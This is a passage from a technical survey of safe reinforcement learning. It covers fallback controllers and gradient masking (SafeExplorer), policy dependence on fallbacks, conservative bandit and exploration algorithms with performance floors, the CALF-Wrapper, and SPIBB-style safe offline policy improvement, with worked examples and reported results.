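They prove that each application of this update shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of estimates to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Repeated updates therefore converge to a single solution, the best value achievable within the rules. In the warehouse, if the rules forbid driving past a working monitor, the short cut is worth nothing, and the best plan is to switch the monitor off unless the rules forbid that too. The restricted update gives accurate values for a constrained robot, but those values now depend on the constraint, so the robot can learn to avoid it.

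The practical algorithm restricts only the value updates. It still improves the task policy using estimates for all actions, including forbidden ones that the robot has never tried, so the policy may drift towards proposing actions that happen to have high estimates. The system would block the forbidden ones, but it would have to intervene more often. On a benchmark of 26 Atari games with 100,000 steps of play each, Cai and colleagues report an average score 45% higher than that of earlier methods that combine recorded and new data. They also changed how their method samples training data, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the restricted updates.

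### Removing the fallback's steps from the gradient

PPO is a *policy-gradient* method, which means that it adjusts the policy's parameters, written $\theta$, in the direction that most increases the expected return. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, worked out what that direction is when a fallback controls part of each run. Their fallback takes over whenever a legged robot leaves a region $M$ of states near its normal upright pose, which designers define by the height and tilt of its body. The robot therefore follows a mixed policy:

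$$\pi_\theta^{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} \pi_\theta(a \mid s) & \text{if } s \in M, \\ \pi_{\text{fallback}}(a \mid s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The probability of a whole run $\tau$ is a product of the probabilities of its parts:

$$p(\tau) = p(s_1)\,\prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, \prod_{t:\, s_t \in M} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, \prod_{t:\, s_t \notin M} \pi_{\text{fallback}}(a_t \mid s_t).$$

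Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to $\theta$ removes every term that doesn't depend on $\theta$. A change in the task policy's parameters alters neither the laws of motion $P$ nor what the fallback does in a given state, so both drop out. Only the task policy's own steps remain:

$$\nabla_\theta J^{\text{mix}} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\sum_{t:\, s_t \in M} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right) r(\tau)\right],$$

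where $r(\tau)$ is the return of the run and $J^{\text{mix}}$ is the expected return of the two policies together. The update skips the fallback's steps, a technique called *masking*, but their consequences still count through $r(\tau)$. If an intervention ends in a fall, the return is low, and the task policy's actions that led to it become less likely.

This also explains PPO's trouble with executed actions on the pendulum. Storing executed actions adds a term to the policy gradient for every step the fallback took. When a policy samples its own actions, these terms cancel on average unless some actions lead to better returns than others. A fallback that always brakes contributes only terms for braking, so nothing cancels them. Any run with a positive return then makes braking more likely, even if braking was a mistake.

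Daneshmand and colleagues say that storing proposed actions also biases on-policy training, but by the same derivation it appears not to. When proposed actions are stored, the fallback is part of the environment, and the environment's terms drop out of the derivation. A proposal that the system discards has no effect on the return, so its term averages to zero and adds only noise, which masking removes.

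The theorem applies only when the state alone determines whether the fallback acts. Under the one-step check, the fallback acts when the proposed action fails the check, so the probability that it acts depends on $\theta$ and its term no longer drops out of the gradient. Storing the proposed actions still gives the correct gradient in this case, provided the check and the fallback stay fixed.

#### Why reweighting the data fails

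The standard correction for data from another policy is *importance sampling*, which weights each step by how much more often the task policy would have taken the same action:

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{fallback}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

If the fallback brakes half the time in some state and the task policy would brake one time in ten, a braking step gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. But motor commands are continuous, so the weight is a ratio of densities, and a deterministic fallback has no density because it puts all its probability on a single command. The weight is therefore undefined at the steps it was meant to correct. Capping large weights, a common remedy when they vary too much, doesn't help when the weight is undefined.

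If the fallback policy is stochastic, the importance-sampling ratio between the two policies is defined. But the fallback is designed to act very differently from the task policy, so the importance weights vary enormously. Daneshmand and colleagues measured gradient variances up to 13 orders of magnitude higher with these weights than with masking. Capping the weights reduced the reward by 40% on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot.

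### What SafeExplorer adds and what it achieved

Masking discards every step outside $M$, so the task policy learns little about getting back to safety. SafeExplorer therefore adds three things to it.

- When an intervention succeeds after $k$ steps, SafeExplorer sets the value of the state where it began to $\gamma^k$ times the value of the state where the task policy resumed. If the robot falls, it uses the discounted final reward instead. This is exact up to the error in the later estimate if the motion and the fallback are deterministic.
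- The task policy learns to imitate the fallback's actions, but only from interventions that succeeded.
- The region $M$ starts small and grows steadily during training, so interventions become rarer.

The training signal contains no ordinary reward during an intervention, so longer interventions reduce the value more. On Ant, the average intervention lasted 159 steps, which at a discount of 0.99 cuts the value of later rewards to about 20%. This discourages the task policy from leaving $M$, so no penalty needs tuning.

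Daneshmand and colleagues tested the method in simulation on HalfCheetah (the two-legged runner), Ant and a model of the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. Their main results are averages over ten random seeds. As fallbacks, they used neural networks they had trained beforehand to stand and stabilise.

| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training falls, standard PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
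| Training falls, SafeExplorer | 15.3 | 866 | 830 |
| Reduction | 255 times | 43 times | 21 times |
| Falls while training the fallback | 168 | 17,723 | 5,469 |
| Reduction if those falls count | 21.3 times | 2.0 times | 2.8 times |
| Interventions that ended in a fall | 0.2% | 8.7% | 3.0% |

SafeExplorer matched or exceeded PPO's reward on all three robots. The large reductions in falls apply only to a team that already has a fallback. A team that had to train one first would only halve its falls on Ant, although it could reuse the fallback in later runs and might train it in a rig where falls do little damage.

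Constrained policy optimisation, which has no fallback, fell 838 times on Ant, about as often as SafeExplorer, but earned less than half the reward. On Go1 it fell 37,364 times, more than twice as often as standard PPO.

These results depend on more than masking. On HalfCheetah, the masking-only version scored lowest, at 1,982 points. Calculating the values after interventions raised the score to 3,870 with five seeds, but a second batch with ten seeds averaged only 2,608. On Ant, selective imitation added 2,524 points, and without it no version reached the researchers' threshold for success on more than two of ten seeds. In one representative run with selective imitation, the robot survived 91% of its departures from $M$, compared with 70% in a run without it. The imitation seems to have kept the robot in states from which its weak fallback could still save it.

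A bad enough fallback is worse than none. On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker, poor fallbacks produced roughly three times as many falls as standard PPO and prevented the robot from learning its task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing a fallback before task training by starting it in states where the robot would otherwise fall and counting how often it prevents the fall. On Walker2D, this count predicted the results of task training, but the fallback's own training score did not.

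None of these runs involved a physical robot, and each run on Ant represents about 111 hours of robot time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022) provides some hardware evidence for the general approach. A real four-legged robot learned with a fallback that took over when the task policy broke the safety constraints, and it fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes.

### Taking the fallback away

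A policy trained with a fallback may learn to rely on it. Hamilton and colleagues tested this by evaluating every trained agent with the fallback on and off. In their docking task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 m from another and must come within 20 m of it at less than 0.2 m/s. The speed limit falls as the spacecraft gets closer. The table gives averages over ten PPO agents for each method in the two-dimensional version of the task, with a fallback that used a precomputed boundary.

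| Training method | Success with fallback | Success without | Violations per run without | Steps per run without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 | 261 |
| No fallback, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.1 | 759 |
| Fallback, proposed action stored | 85% | 83% | 155 | 230 |
| The same, with a penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.2 | 703 |
| Fallback, executed action stored | 0% | 0% | 18 | 18 |

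The agents trained on proposed actions without a penalty broke the speed limit on about two thirds of their steps once the fallback was removed. Judged by success rates alone, they would have seemed able to manage without it. During training the fallback had enforced the limit for them, so they had lost no reward for trying to speed. A penalty of only 0.001 points per intervention, compared with 1 point for docking, almost eliminated the violations.

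The penalty doesn't always prevent dependence. When the monitor instead simulated the fallback forward, as Bastani's check does, removing the fallback cut success from 92% to 34% for agents without the penalty and from 73% to 46% for agents with it. In the three-dimensional version, agents with the penalty did as well alone (92%) as with the fallback (89%). Results varied widely between random seeds, and Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a fallback always carries some risk of dependence.

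The most reliable method across their experiments was to train without a fallback and penalise violations. They recommend combining a fallback with a penalty only when training itself has to be safe. They also tried to replicate earlier studies and found that some had made the task easier for the safe method, for example by starting it from a narrower range of positions. Under equal conditions, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

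Daneshmand and colleagues treat the fallback as permanent, but they also tested the task policy without it after training. On Ant, SafeExplorer's task policy scored 3,124 alone and fell 90 times in these tests, while standard PPO scored 299 and fell 939 times. On Go1, the task policy scored lower alone than with the fallback, which still controlled about 5% of steps at the end of training.

An intervention rate of 5% does not show how often the robot would be in danger without the fallback. The fallback ends each excursion by returning the robot to familiar states. Without it, the task policy would have to act in states where it has never been in control, and one excursion could lead to a fall. Daneshmand and colleagues bound the difference between the return $J$ of the task policy alone and that of the mixture:

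$$|J - J^{\text{mix}}| \le \frac{2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\beta,$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step and $\beta$ is the discounted share of time that the task policy alone would spend outside $M$. At a discount of 0.99, the bound says nothing useful unless $\beta$ is below 1%. Nobody can measure $\beta$ while the fallback is active, so the designers have to switch it off in a simulator or somewhere else where falls do no harm. Even 1,000 test runs without a violation leave room, at 95% confidence, for a true rate of about 0.3% per run.

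Some designs rely on the fallback from the start. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains a controller to choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one, so that it communicates less often. Disabling the shield and its penalty reduced the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on a cart-pole. The controller can wait longer because the shield catches its mistakes, so those waits would no longer be safe if the shield were removed after training.

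The fallback must stay in place if the task policy was trained without a penalty for interventions, if its learning algorithm ignores overrides, or if the policy still triggers interventions when training ends. The fallback must also stay if even one violation is unacceptable, because no finite number of tests can show that the task policy will never cause one.

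## Limiting how often the task policy may act

The switching rules described so far test whether a particular action is dangerous. Some systems have no such test because the harm builds up slowly. For example, a company trying out new versions of its website can survive any one bad version, but a long run of them could ruin it. Designers of such a system can instead limit how often the task policy acts and use a baseline or fallback policy the rest of the time.

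### Earning a budget for experiments

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) describes a fictional company that earns money from clicks on its landing page. The manager suspects other content would earn more, but the company needs cash and can never afford to fall more than 10% behind what the present page would have earned. The manager is afraid to use a standard learning algorithm because such algorithms try many poor options at the start.

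This is a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines. In each round the program picks one of several options and receives a random reward, and its choice has no effect on later rounds. One option is the baseline, with average reward $\mu_0$. If $\mu_{(i)}$ is the average reward of the option chosen in round $i$, the program must satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \mu_{(i)} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_0 \quad \text{for every } t,$$

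where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the baseline's earnings that the company is willing to lose. The constraint uses averages, so a good option that has an unlucky day does not break it.

The program's *budget* is the left side minus the right side. Suppose the baseline earns 10 points per episode and $\alpha$ is 0.1, so the program has to average at least 9. Each baseline episode adds 1 point to the budget and an episode that earns nothing subtracts 9, so nine baseline episodes offset one complete failure. An experiment that earns 8 subtracts only 1 point, and one that earns 12 adds 3, so a successful experiment makes room for more experiments.

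An experiment's reward is unknown in advance, so Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, uses optimistic reward estimates to propose an option and pessimistic ones to check the budget.

1. For each option, the program computes a range that contains the true average reward with high probability. The range narrows as data accumulate.
2. It proposes the option with the highest upper end. This is the standard UCB (upper confidence bound) algorithm.
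3. It recalculates the budget, including the proposed round, as if every option other than the baseline earned only the lower end of its range.
4. If the result is not negative, the program tries the proposed option. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

An untried option has a lower end of zero, so the program counts the first trial as a complete failure and needs nine baseline rounds to offset it. Later data can raise the lower end, and the program then recalculates and counts the earlier trials as smaller losses. This can take many trials. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, the average reward per round was 0.5 for the baseline, 0.6 for the best option and 0.4 for three others. With the tighter of their two formulas for the range, the best option needs about 48 trials before its lower end rises above zero. Until then, each trial takes nine baseline rounds to offset.

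#### What the constraint costs

Researchers measure the cost of learning by *regret*, the reward lost compared with choosing the best option from the start. For $K$ options besides the baseline and $n$ rounds, the regret of Conservative UCB is at most of order

$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where $L$ grows only logarithmically with $n$. The first term is the regret of the ordinary algorithm without a constraint, and the second is the price of the constraint. Cutting the permitted loss from 10% to 1% makes the second term ten times larger, but over a long enough run it is still small compared with the first.

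A simpler method would play the baseline until the budget covers the most the ordinary algorithm could lose, then run that algorithm freely. This multiplies the worst-case regret by about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 20 in the simulation with $\alpha = 0.1$. Mixing baseline rounds with experiments adds much less regret because most experiments lose far less than the worst case.

Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better than theirs in the worst case, even one that must satisfy the constraint only in the last round. An earlier algorithm designed for that weaker requirement had low regret in their simulations, but it explored heavily at the beginning and violated the constraint in those rounds. If an adversary can choose the rewards of the other options, the extra term in their bound grows to order $KL^2/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$. They leave open whether that increase is necessary.

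### When an experiment changes the situation

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) allows a baseline policy that picks different actions in different rounds, as a company might show different pages to different visitors. It still assumes that these choices have no lasting effects. Reinforcement learning drops that assumption, so returning to the baseline may not rebuild the budget.

Suppose a shop earns 10 points a day under its usual ordering rule, and an experiment with smaller orders leaves the shelves almost empty. The owner goes back to the usual rule, but deliveries take three days, and the shop earns only 4 points a day until they arrive. Each of those days takes 5 points from the budget, whereas a normal day adds 1. The shop therefore needs 15 normal days to make up for the three bad ones, plus more to make up for any loss on the day of the experiment. A program that counted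 only that day's loss would have approved the experiment too easily, because it would have left out the losses during the recovery.

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, first had to decide what the program should compare with the baseline. Comparing actual rewards is too strict, since even the best policy can fall behind through bad luck. Comparing long-run averages is too loose, because it ignores what happens while the shop recovers. They settled on the expected total reward of the sequence of policies the program has chosen:

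$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i \,\middle|\, \pi_1,\dots,\pi_t\right] \ge (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i \,\middle|\, \pi_{\text{baseline}}\right].$$

Both sides of the constraint use the same starting state, and the constraint must hold at every time with high probability. The left side includes the days of low stock because they resulted from the policies the program chose.

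To check the constraint, their algorithm builds a set of models that fit the data so far. It picks the policy that would do best in the most favourable model, then estimates that policy's reward in the least favourable one. It subtracts an allowance for what a policy could lose by starting in a bad state. If the total is too low, the algorithm runs the baseline for the next stretch. It still learns while doing so, because data from either policy improve the model.

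The regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, the same order as without the constraint. However, the baseline may have to act more often than in the bandit problem, where its rounds grow only logarithmically. Ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and smaller terms, the bound on its steps is

$$\frac{\Upsilon}{\alpha g}\sqrt{SAT}.$$

Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $g$ is the baseline's average reward per step, and $\Upsilon$ is the longest average time any policy takes to get from one state to another.

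$\Upsilon$ is finite only if every policy eventually reaches every state from every other state. This is even stronger than the usual assumption, which requires only that some policy can do so. The theorem therefore does not cover a robot that can drive off a dock. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether continuing tasks require the stronger assumption. If the task consists of short episodes that all begin in the same state, the restart undoes the effects of an experiment, and the number of baseline episodes again grows only logarithmically. But a real robot can restart only if it still works or someone repairs it.

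The experiment used a simulated warehouse with room for six items. The baseline policy restocked to four items and earned 0.565 per step, against 0.603 for the best policy. Over 100 runs of 70,000 steps, the conservative algorithm always satisfied the constraint. The ordinary version learned faster but broke the constraint for a significant part of the first 15,000 steps, particularly when $\alpha$ was small. The simulation is a fair test of how the algorithm tracks the constraint, but mistakes in it do little harm and the stock always recovers.

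Counting transitions between states is impractical when states are continuous, such as the joint angles of a robot arm. In *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023) instead estimate a new policy's reward by applying importance sampling to recorded runs and capping very large weights. The laws of motion cancel out of the weights, so the program needs no model of them.

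Importance sampling worked badly in SafeExplorer's experiments because the two policies behaved very differently. Daoudi and colleagues rule this problem out by assuming that every policy the program might choose overlaps enough with the mixture of earlier ones. Designers have to ensure this when they define the set of policies. Under this assumption, Daoudi and colleagues prove that the constraint holds with high probability and that the extra regret grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes.

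### A floor for every episode

A floor on total reward permits a disaster once the program has built up enough surplus reward. In the example, 900 baseline episodes build a surplus of 900 points, enough for 100 episodes in a row that earn nothing. A heavy penalty for harm only means that the surplus takes longer to build. If the penalty for a collision is 1,000 points, an episode with a collision and no other reward uses up 1,009 points, which the floor permits after 1,009 baseline episodes.

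Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, close off saving by setting a floor $\gamma$ for each episode separately:

$$\mathbb{P}\left[V_r^{\pi_k} \ge \gamma \text{ for every episode } k\right] \ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the policy for episode $k$, and $\delta$ is a small probability of error. Extra reward from earlier episodes can no longer offset losses from exploration, so each episode must meet the floor on its own. If the baseline has an expected reward of 10 and the floor is 9, the program can risk one point of expected reward per episode.

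StepMix follows the baseline policy for the first part of an episode and an optimistic policy for the rest.

1. The program computes the optimistic policy from the data so far.
2. It constructs a series of candidates that follow the baseline for the first $h$ steps and the optimistic policy afterwards. With $h = 0$ the candidate is purely optimistic, and with $h$ equal to the length of the episode it is the baseline.
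3. It computes a pessimistic estimate of each candidate's value and finds the smallest $h$ whose estimate reaches the floor.
4. If that $h$ is above zero, it mixes the candidate with the next more adventurous one, choosing the proportions so that the pessimistic estimate falls exactly on the floor.

For example, if the two estimates are 9.4 and 8.6 and the floor is 9, the program gives them equal weight. The two candidates differ in a single step, so mixing them means choosing at random at that step. If no candidate reaches the floor, there is not yet enough data to confirm even the baseline's value, and the program runs the baseline to collect more.

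A second algorithm, EpsMix, randomly chooses either the baseline or the optimistic policy at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. If their pessimistic estimates are 10 and 0, it picks the optimistic policy with probability 0.1, since $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0 = 9$. One episode in ten may then get no reward, the same failure rate that the floor on total reward allowed. Unlike that floor, EpsMix doesn't let the program accumulate an allowance for failures and then schedule a hundred in a row.

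Even under StepMix, a floor for every episode does not guarantee that a robot learning to walk will avoid damage, although Li and colleagues suggest it could. The floor has the same weakness as a limit on average cost. A policy that earns 18 points half the time and breaks the robot the other half, earning nothing, averages 9 points and satisfies the constraint.

The stricter floor adds little regret. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, the main term over $K$ episodes is of order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$, which is the best possible order even without a constraint. The extra terms grow at most logarithmically with $K$. Two earlier algorithms for general per-episode constraints, OptPess-LP and DOPE, have regret bounds whose main term is multiplied by a factor that grows as the constraint tightens.

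Li and colleagues say that their method's extra loss exceeds a known lower limit by only a small constant factor, but that factor depends on the baseline. Let $\Delta_0$ be the baseline's shortfall from the best policy and $\kappa$ the loss that the floor permits. In the table that compares the methods, even the smallest version of their term for the extra loss is $1+\Delta_0/\kappa$ times the lower limit. If the baseline is 5 points below the best policy and the floor permits a loss of 1, the factor is 6.

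They tested both algorithms on randomly generated problems with five states, five actions and three steps per episode. Neither fell below the floor in any setting, while an unconstrained algorithm did in early episodes. In a separate comparison on a smaller problem, DOPE stopped following the baseline sooner than StepMix but had much higher regret, and OptPess-LP never stopped following it. Designers should therefore check that a conservative learner explores at all, since one that always plays the baseline satisfies every floor below the baseline's value.

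### A limited number of turns

A task may require the system to reach a goal and stay there, such as balancing a pendulum upright. Guaranteeing this is different from guaranteeing a performance floor or keeping the system out of the unsafe set. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) assumes that a fallback policy can already reach and hold the goal, though perhaps slowly or inefficiently. Its method, CALF-Wrapper (for "critic as Lyapunov function"), adds a trained task policy and limits how often it acts, so that the fallback eventually takes control permanently.

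The switching rule uses the task policy's critic, a network that estimates the reward still to come from each state. It does not estimate danger. The program keeps a record value $v_t$, which starts as the critic's estimate for the first state. At each step outside the goal set, the task policy acts if

$$\hat V(s_t) \ge v_t + \nu \quad \text{or} \quad u_t < \rho_t.$$

The first condition requires the critic's value to exceed the record by a margin $\nu$, and the new value then becomes the record. In the second condition, $u_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\rho_t$ is a probability that shrinks over time. The fallback acts if neither condition holds and, by default, whenever the system is inside the goal set.

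Suppose the critic's values never exceed 100, the first state has a value of −100, and the margin is 10. If the fallback brings the system to a state with a value of −93, it stays in control, because the value must be at least −90 for the task policy to act. At −88 the task policy gets one step, and the value must then reach −78 before it can act again. Progress made by the fallback can therefore allow the task policy to act.

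#### Why the turns run out

Every record-based turn raises the record by at least $\nu$, and the record can't exceed the critic's highest possible value. If the critic's values span a range of 200 and the margin $\nu$ is 10, there can be at most 20 such turns, however long the run is. If the critic network has no upper limit, clipping its output can provide one.

The random turns also run out. Malaniya and colleagues set $\rho_t = p\lambda^t$, with $\lambda$ below 1, so their expected number is at most

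$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} p\lambda^t = \frac{p}{1-\lambda}.$$

With $p = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, this is 20. Because the average number of turns is finite, the task policy takes only finitely many turns with probability one, and after its last turn the system follows the fallback. If the fallback reaches the goal with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ from every state, so does the combined system.

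The proof assumes almost nothing about the critic's accuracy. Even a critic that gives random values can set only a finite number of records, although it sets them at the wrong moments.

The fallback, however, has to work from every state in which the task policy might leave the system, whereas SAILR's fallback had to be safe only from the states where runs begin. Braking would not qualify here for a car with a wall ahead, because the task policy could use one of its 20 turns to accelerate until the car can no longer stop. The theorem excludes such a state by assumption, and the wrapper does not check for it.

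The theorem also gives no deadline for reaching the goal. A second theorem gives a probabilistic one if designers know how quickly the fallback approaches the goal and the critic meets some further conditions. The main step is to count the stretches of fallback control. Twenty turns by the task policy divide a run into at most 21 such stretches. If the fallback needs 50 uninterrupted steps, a run of 1,050 steps must include a stretch that long, provided there are no random turns. Random turns would make the wait longer.

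#### Results in four simulations

Malaniya and colleagues ran 100 trials for each setting on four tasks. In two of them, a pendulum and a pole on a moving cart had to swing upright and stay there. An underwater vehicle had to reach an opening at the surface while avoiding a contaminated zone. A mobile robot had to reach a goal and could earn 50 points by catching a moving treasure on the way.

The table gives average returns for well-trained task policies and, in brackets, the share of trials that ended in the goal set. Outside the goal set, random draws alone gave the task policy about 10% of turns in the "Guarded" setting and 70% in the "High" setting.

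| Task | Steps per trial | Fallback alone | Guarded | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 200 | −373 (100%) | −203 (100%) | −274 (92%) |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 1,000 | −763 (100%) | −481 (100%) | −440 (100%) |
| Underwater vehicle | 1,500 | −660 (100%) | −498 (100%) | −522 (100%) |
| Treasure robot | 1,000 | −30 (100%) | 33 (100%) | 34 (6%) |

On the first three tasks, the task policy alone averaged rewards of −341, −625 and −539, and reached the goal in 77%, 92% and 100% of trials. Guarded averaged a higher reward than either of its component policies on all three, though its advantage over the task policy on the cart-pole was not statistically significant. It also averaged a higher reward on every task than policies trained with a penalty for missing the goal. This is good evidence that the two policies can complement each other. The wrapper needs no model and took less than 0.3 milliseconds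 per step.

The theorem explains little of this success, because the trials were too short for its limits to matter. For the pendulum, the margin was only 0.0155, so a critic value rising from −100 to zero would allow about 6,450 record-based turns, but a trial lasted only 200 steps. Trials can still end away from the goal before the guarantee takes effect. In the High setting, the robot earned slightly more than in the Guarded setting but ended only 6% of its trials at the goal. The expected number of random turns in an unlimited run was about 1,300, more than the 1,000 steps in a trial.

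In a setting with no random turns, the system still reached the goal in every trial when random noise was added to the critic's values, even when the typical error was 200 times the margin. The noise did reduce reward, as the proof suggests. At that error level, the vehicle's return fell from −560 to −658 and the robot's from 23 to −22, close to what the fallback earns alone. A large positive error can set a record that later states can't beat, so the fallback gets most of the remaining turns.

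A poor task policy can do more damage than a noisy critic. With policies from early in training, Guarded still reached the goal in every trial on all four tasks, but the underwater vehicle's average return was −1,889, almost three times as bad as the fallback's −660. Even with no random turns, it was −1,148. The vehicle probably spent much longer in the contaminated zone, since avoiding it was a large part of the task. The goal-reaching rate doesn't measure time spent there.

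Malaniya and colleagues state that the wrapper does not detect or prevent violations of safety constraints. Designers could add a shield that checks every command, but it would have to check the fallback's commands too, since a policy that reliably reaches the goal may take an unsafe route. Whenever the shield replaced a fallback command, the system would no longer be following the policy that the proof relies on, so the designers would have to show that the fallback still reaches the goal with the shield in place.

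## Copying the baseline policy where recorded data are thin

A conservative learner with a budget can test an idea by trying it, but in *offline* reinforcement learning the program must produce a new policy from a fixed set of records, usually collected by the policy now in use. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) gives crop management and clinical tests as examples. In these fields, the results of a treatment may take years to appear, so a bad update could stay in use for a long time.

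Suppose a warehouse robot's log contains 1,000 trips by the usual route, which averaged 6 points, and one trip through a side aisle. The aisle is usually blocked and would average 2 points over many trips, but it was clear on that trip and earned 10. An ordinary learning algorithm values the aisle at 10 and sends the robot there every time. A robot that could collect new data would soon correct this estimate, but an offline learner has only the log.

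Such mistakes are common because the algorithm picks the action with the highest estimate. If 50 rarely tried actions each have a 10% chance of looking better than the best action, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. The error also spreads, since the value of an action includes the value of the state it leads to. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes the same problem in learned value functions, which may have to extrapolate for actions that the data barely cover.

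### The SPIBB algorithm

Laroche and colleagues' method, SPIBB, lets the new policy differ from the baseline policy only where there are enough data to judge the difference. It needs the recorded data, the baseline's action probabilities and a threshold, $N_\wedge$, for what counts as enough data.

1. The program counts how often each action $a$ occurs in each state $s$. This count is $N(s,a)$.
2. It builds a model of the environment from the frequencies in the data.
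3. Where a count is below the threshold, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for that action.
4. In each state, the rest of the probability goes to whichever of the other actions has the highest value in the model.
5. The program recalculates the values under the new policy and repeats step 4 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose the baseline chooses three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the actions appear 100, 4 and 60 times in the data, and the threshold is 10. The second action keeps its probability of 0.3, however well or badly its four trials went. The remaining 0.7 goes to the better of the first and third actions. If the third is better, the new probabilities are 0, 0.3 and 0.7.

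All of this happens before deployment, so the finished system needs no monitor. It runs a single policy that copies the baseline for some actions and improves on it for others.

Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that may lower the probability of a rarely tried action but not raise it. If the second action looks worst in the example, the variant drops it and gives the best action a probability of 1. The variant has no proof of safety, although it was safer than the original in most of their experiments.

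### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem sets a performance floor. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's value is no more than $\zeta$ below the baseline's, where

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \left(\hat V_r^{\pi} - \hat V_r^{\pi_{\text{baseline}}}\right).$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a return, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\hat V$ is a value calculated in the model. The first term allows for errors in the model. The second is the improvement the model predicts. If the second term is larger than the first, the theorem guarantees a real improvement.

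The proof treats the copied actions as part of the environment, so each decision consists of choosing a well-covered action and then following the baseline until the next free choice. The theorem requires data collected by the baseline because such data include the outcomes of these stretches, even when each copied action is rare. The worked example breaks that requirement, since a policy with the baseline's probabilities would have chosen the second action about 49 times in 164 instead of 4.

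Quadrupling the threshold halves the first term, but it also makes the new policy copy more of the baseline, so the predicted improvement shrinks. A threshold of zero gives ordinary offline learning, and a threshold above every count reproduces the baseline.

The theorem's bound is too large to be of practical use. One test problem has 25 states, four actions, a discount of 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 10 and $\delta = 0.05$, the first term of the bound is about 181. Reducing it to 0.1 would take a threshold of about 33 million. In practice, researchers choose thresholds such as 10 or 20 by experiment, and the evidence that these values are safe comes from the experiments.

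### Experiments with small problems

That problem is a 5 × 5 grid in which the agent moves as intended 75% of the time and earns 1 point for reaching the far corner. The baseline policy has a value of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets of each size, trained a policy on each dataset, and measured both the overall average and the average of the worst 1%.

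Ordinary offline learning beat the baseline on average but regularly produced terrible policies, even from very large datasets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data. SPIBB performed at least as well as the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs, except when the threshold was low and the dataset contained only ten trajectories.

Other cautious methods can fail. Under a method that optimised for the worst plausible model, the agent stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and ignored the goal. RaMDP, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely tried actions, worked well on average with a penalty setting of 0.003, but at 0.002 it behaved like ordinary learning, and at 0.004 the agent avoided the goal.

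On randomly generated problems with a nearly optimal baseline, only the SPIBB methods were safe in the worst 1% of runs. With a poor baseline, they were too cautious on small datasets, and ordinary learning did better. Copying the baseline is therefore most useful when the baseline is good.

### Small changes and unknown baselines

SPIBB treats nine observations as too few and ten as enough. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace this cut-off with a budget for changes in each state:

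$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\left|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_{\text{baseline}}(a \mid s)\right| \le \epsilon.$$

The error estimate $e(s,a)$ is inversely proportional to the square root of the count, so the errors for the three actions in the worked example are proportional to 0.10, 0.50 and 0.13. Moving 0.1 of probability from the first action to the second uses 0.06 of the budget. The same 0.06 would be enough to move 0.26 from the first action to the third. Soft-SPIBB can therefore try a promising rare action a little more often than the baseline does, which SPIBB forbids.

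Its guarantees are harder to rely on. One theorem assumes that uncertainty does not grow too quickly from one step to the next, which can't be checked from the data because it depends on the true environment. The other avoids this assumption, but its proof seems to treat a value calculated in the model as a simple average of independent samples. That value also depends on estimates for later states, which may be based on far fewer observations.

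Both methods need the baseline's probabilities, and these may be unknown if people made the decisions. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate them from how often each action appears in the data. In the worked example the estimates would be 0.61, 0.02 and 0.37, so the second action would keep only 0.02. The estimate adds an error to the guarantee:

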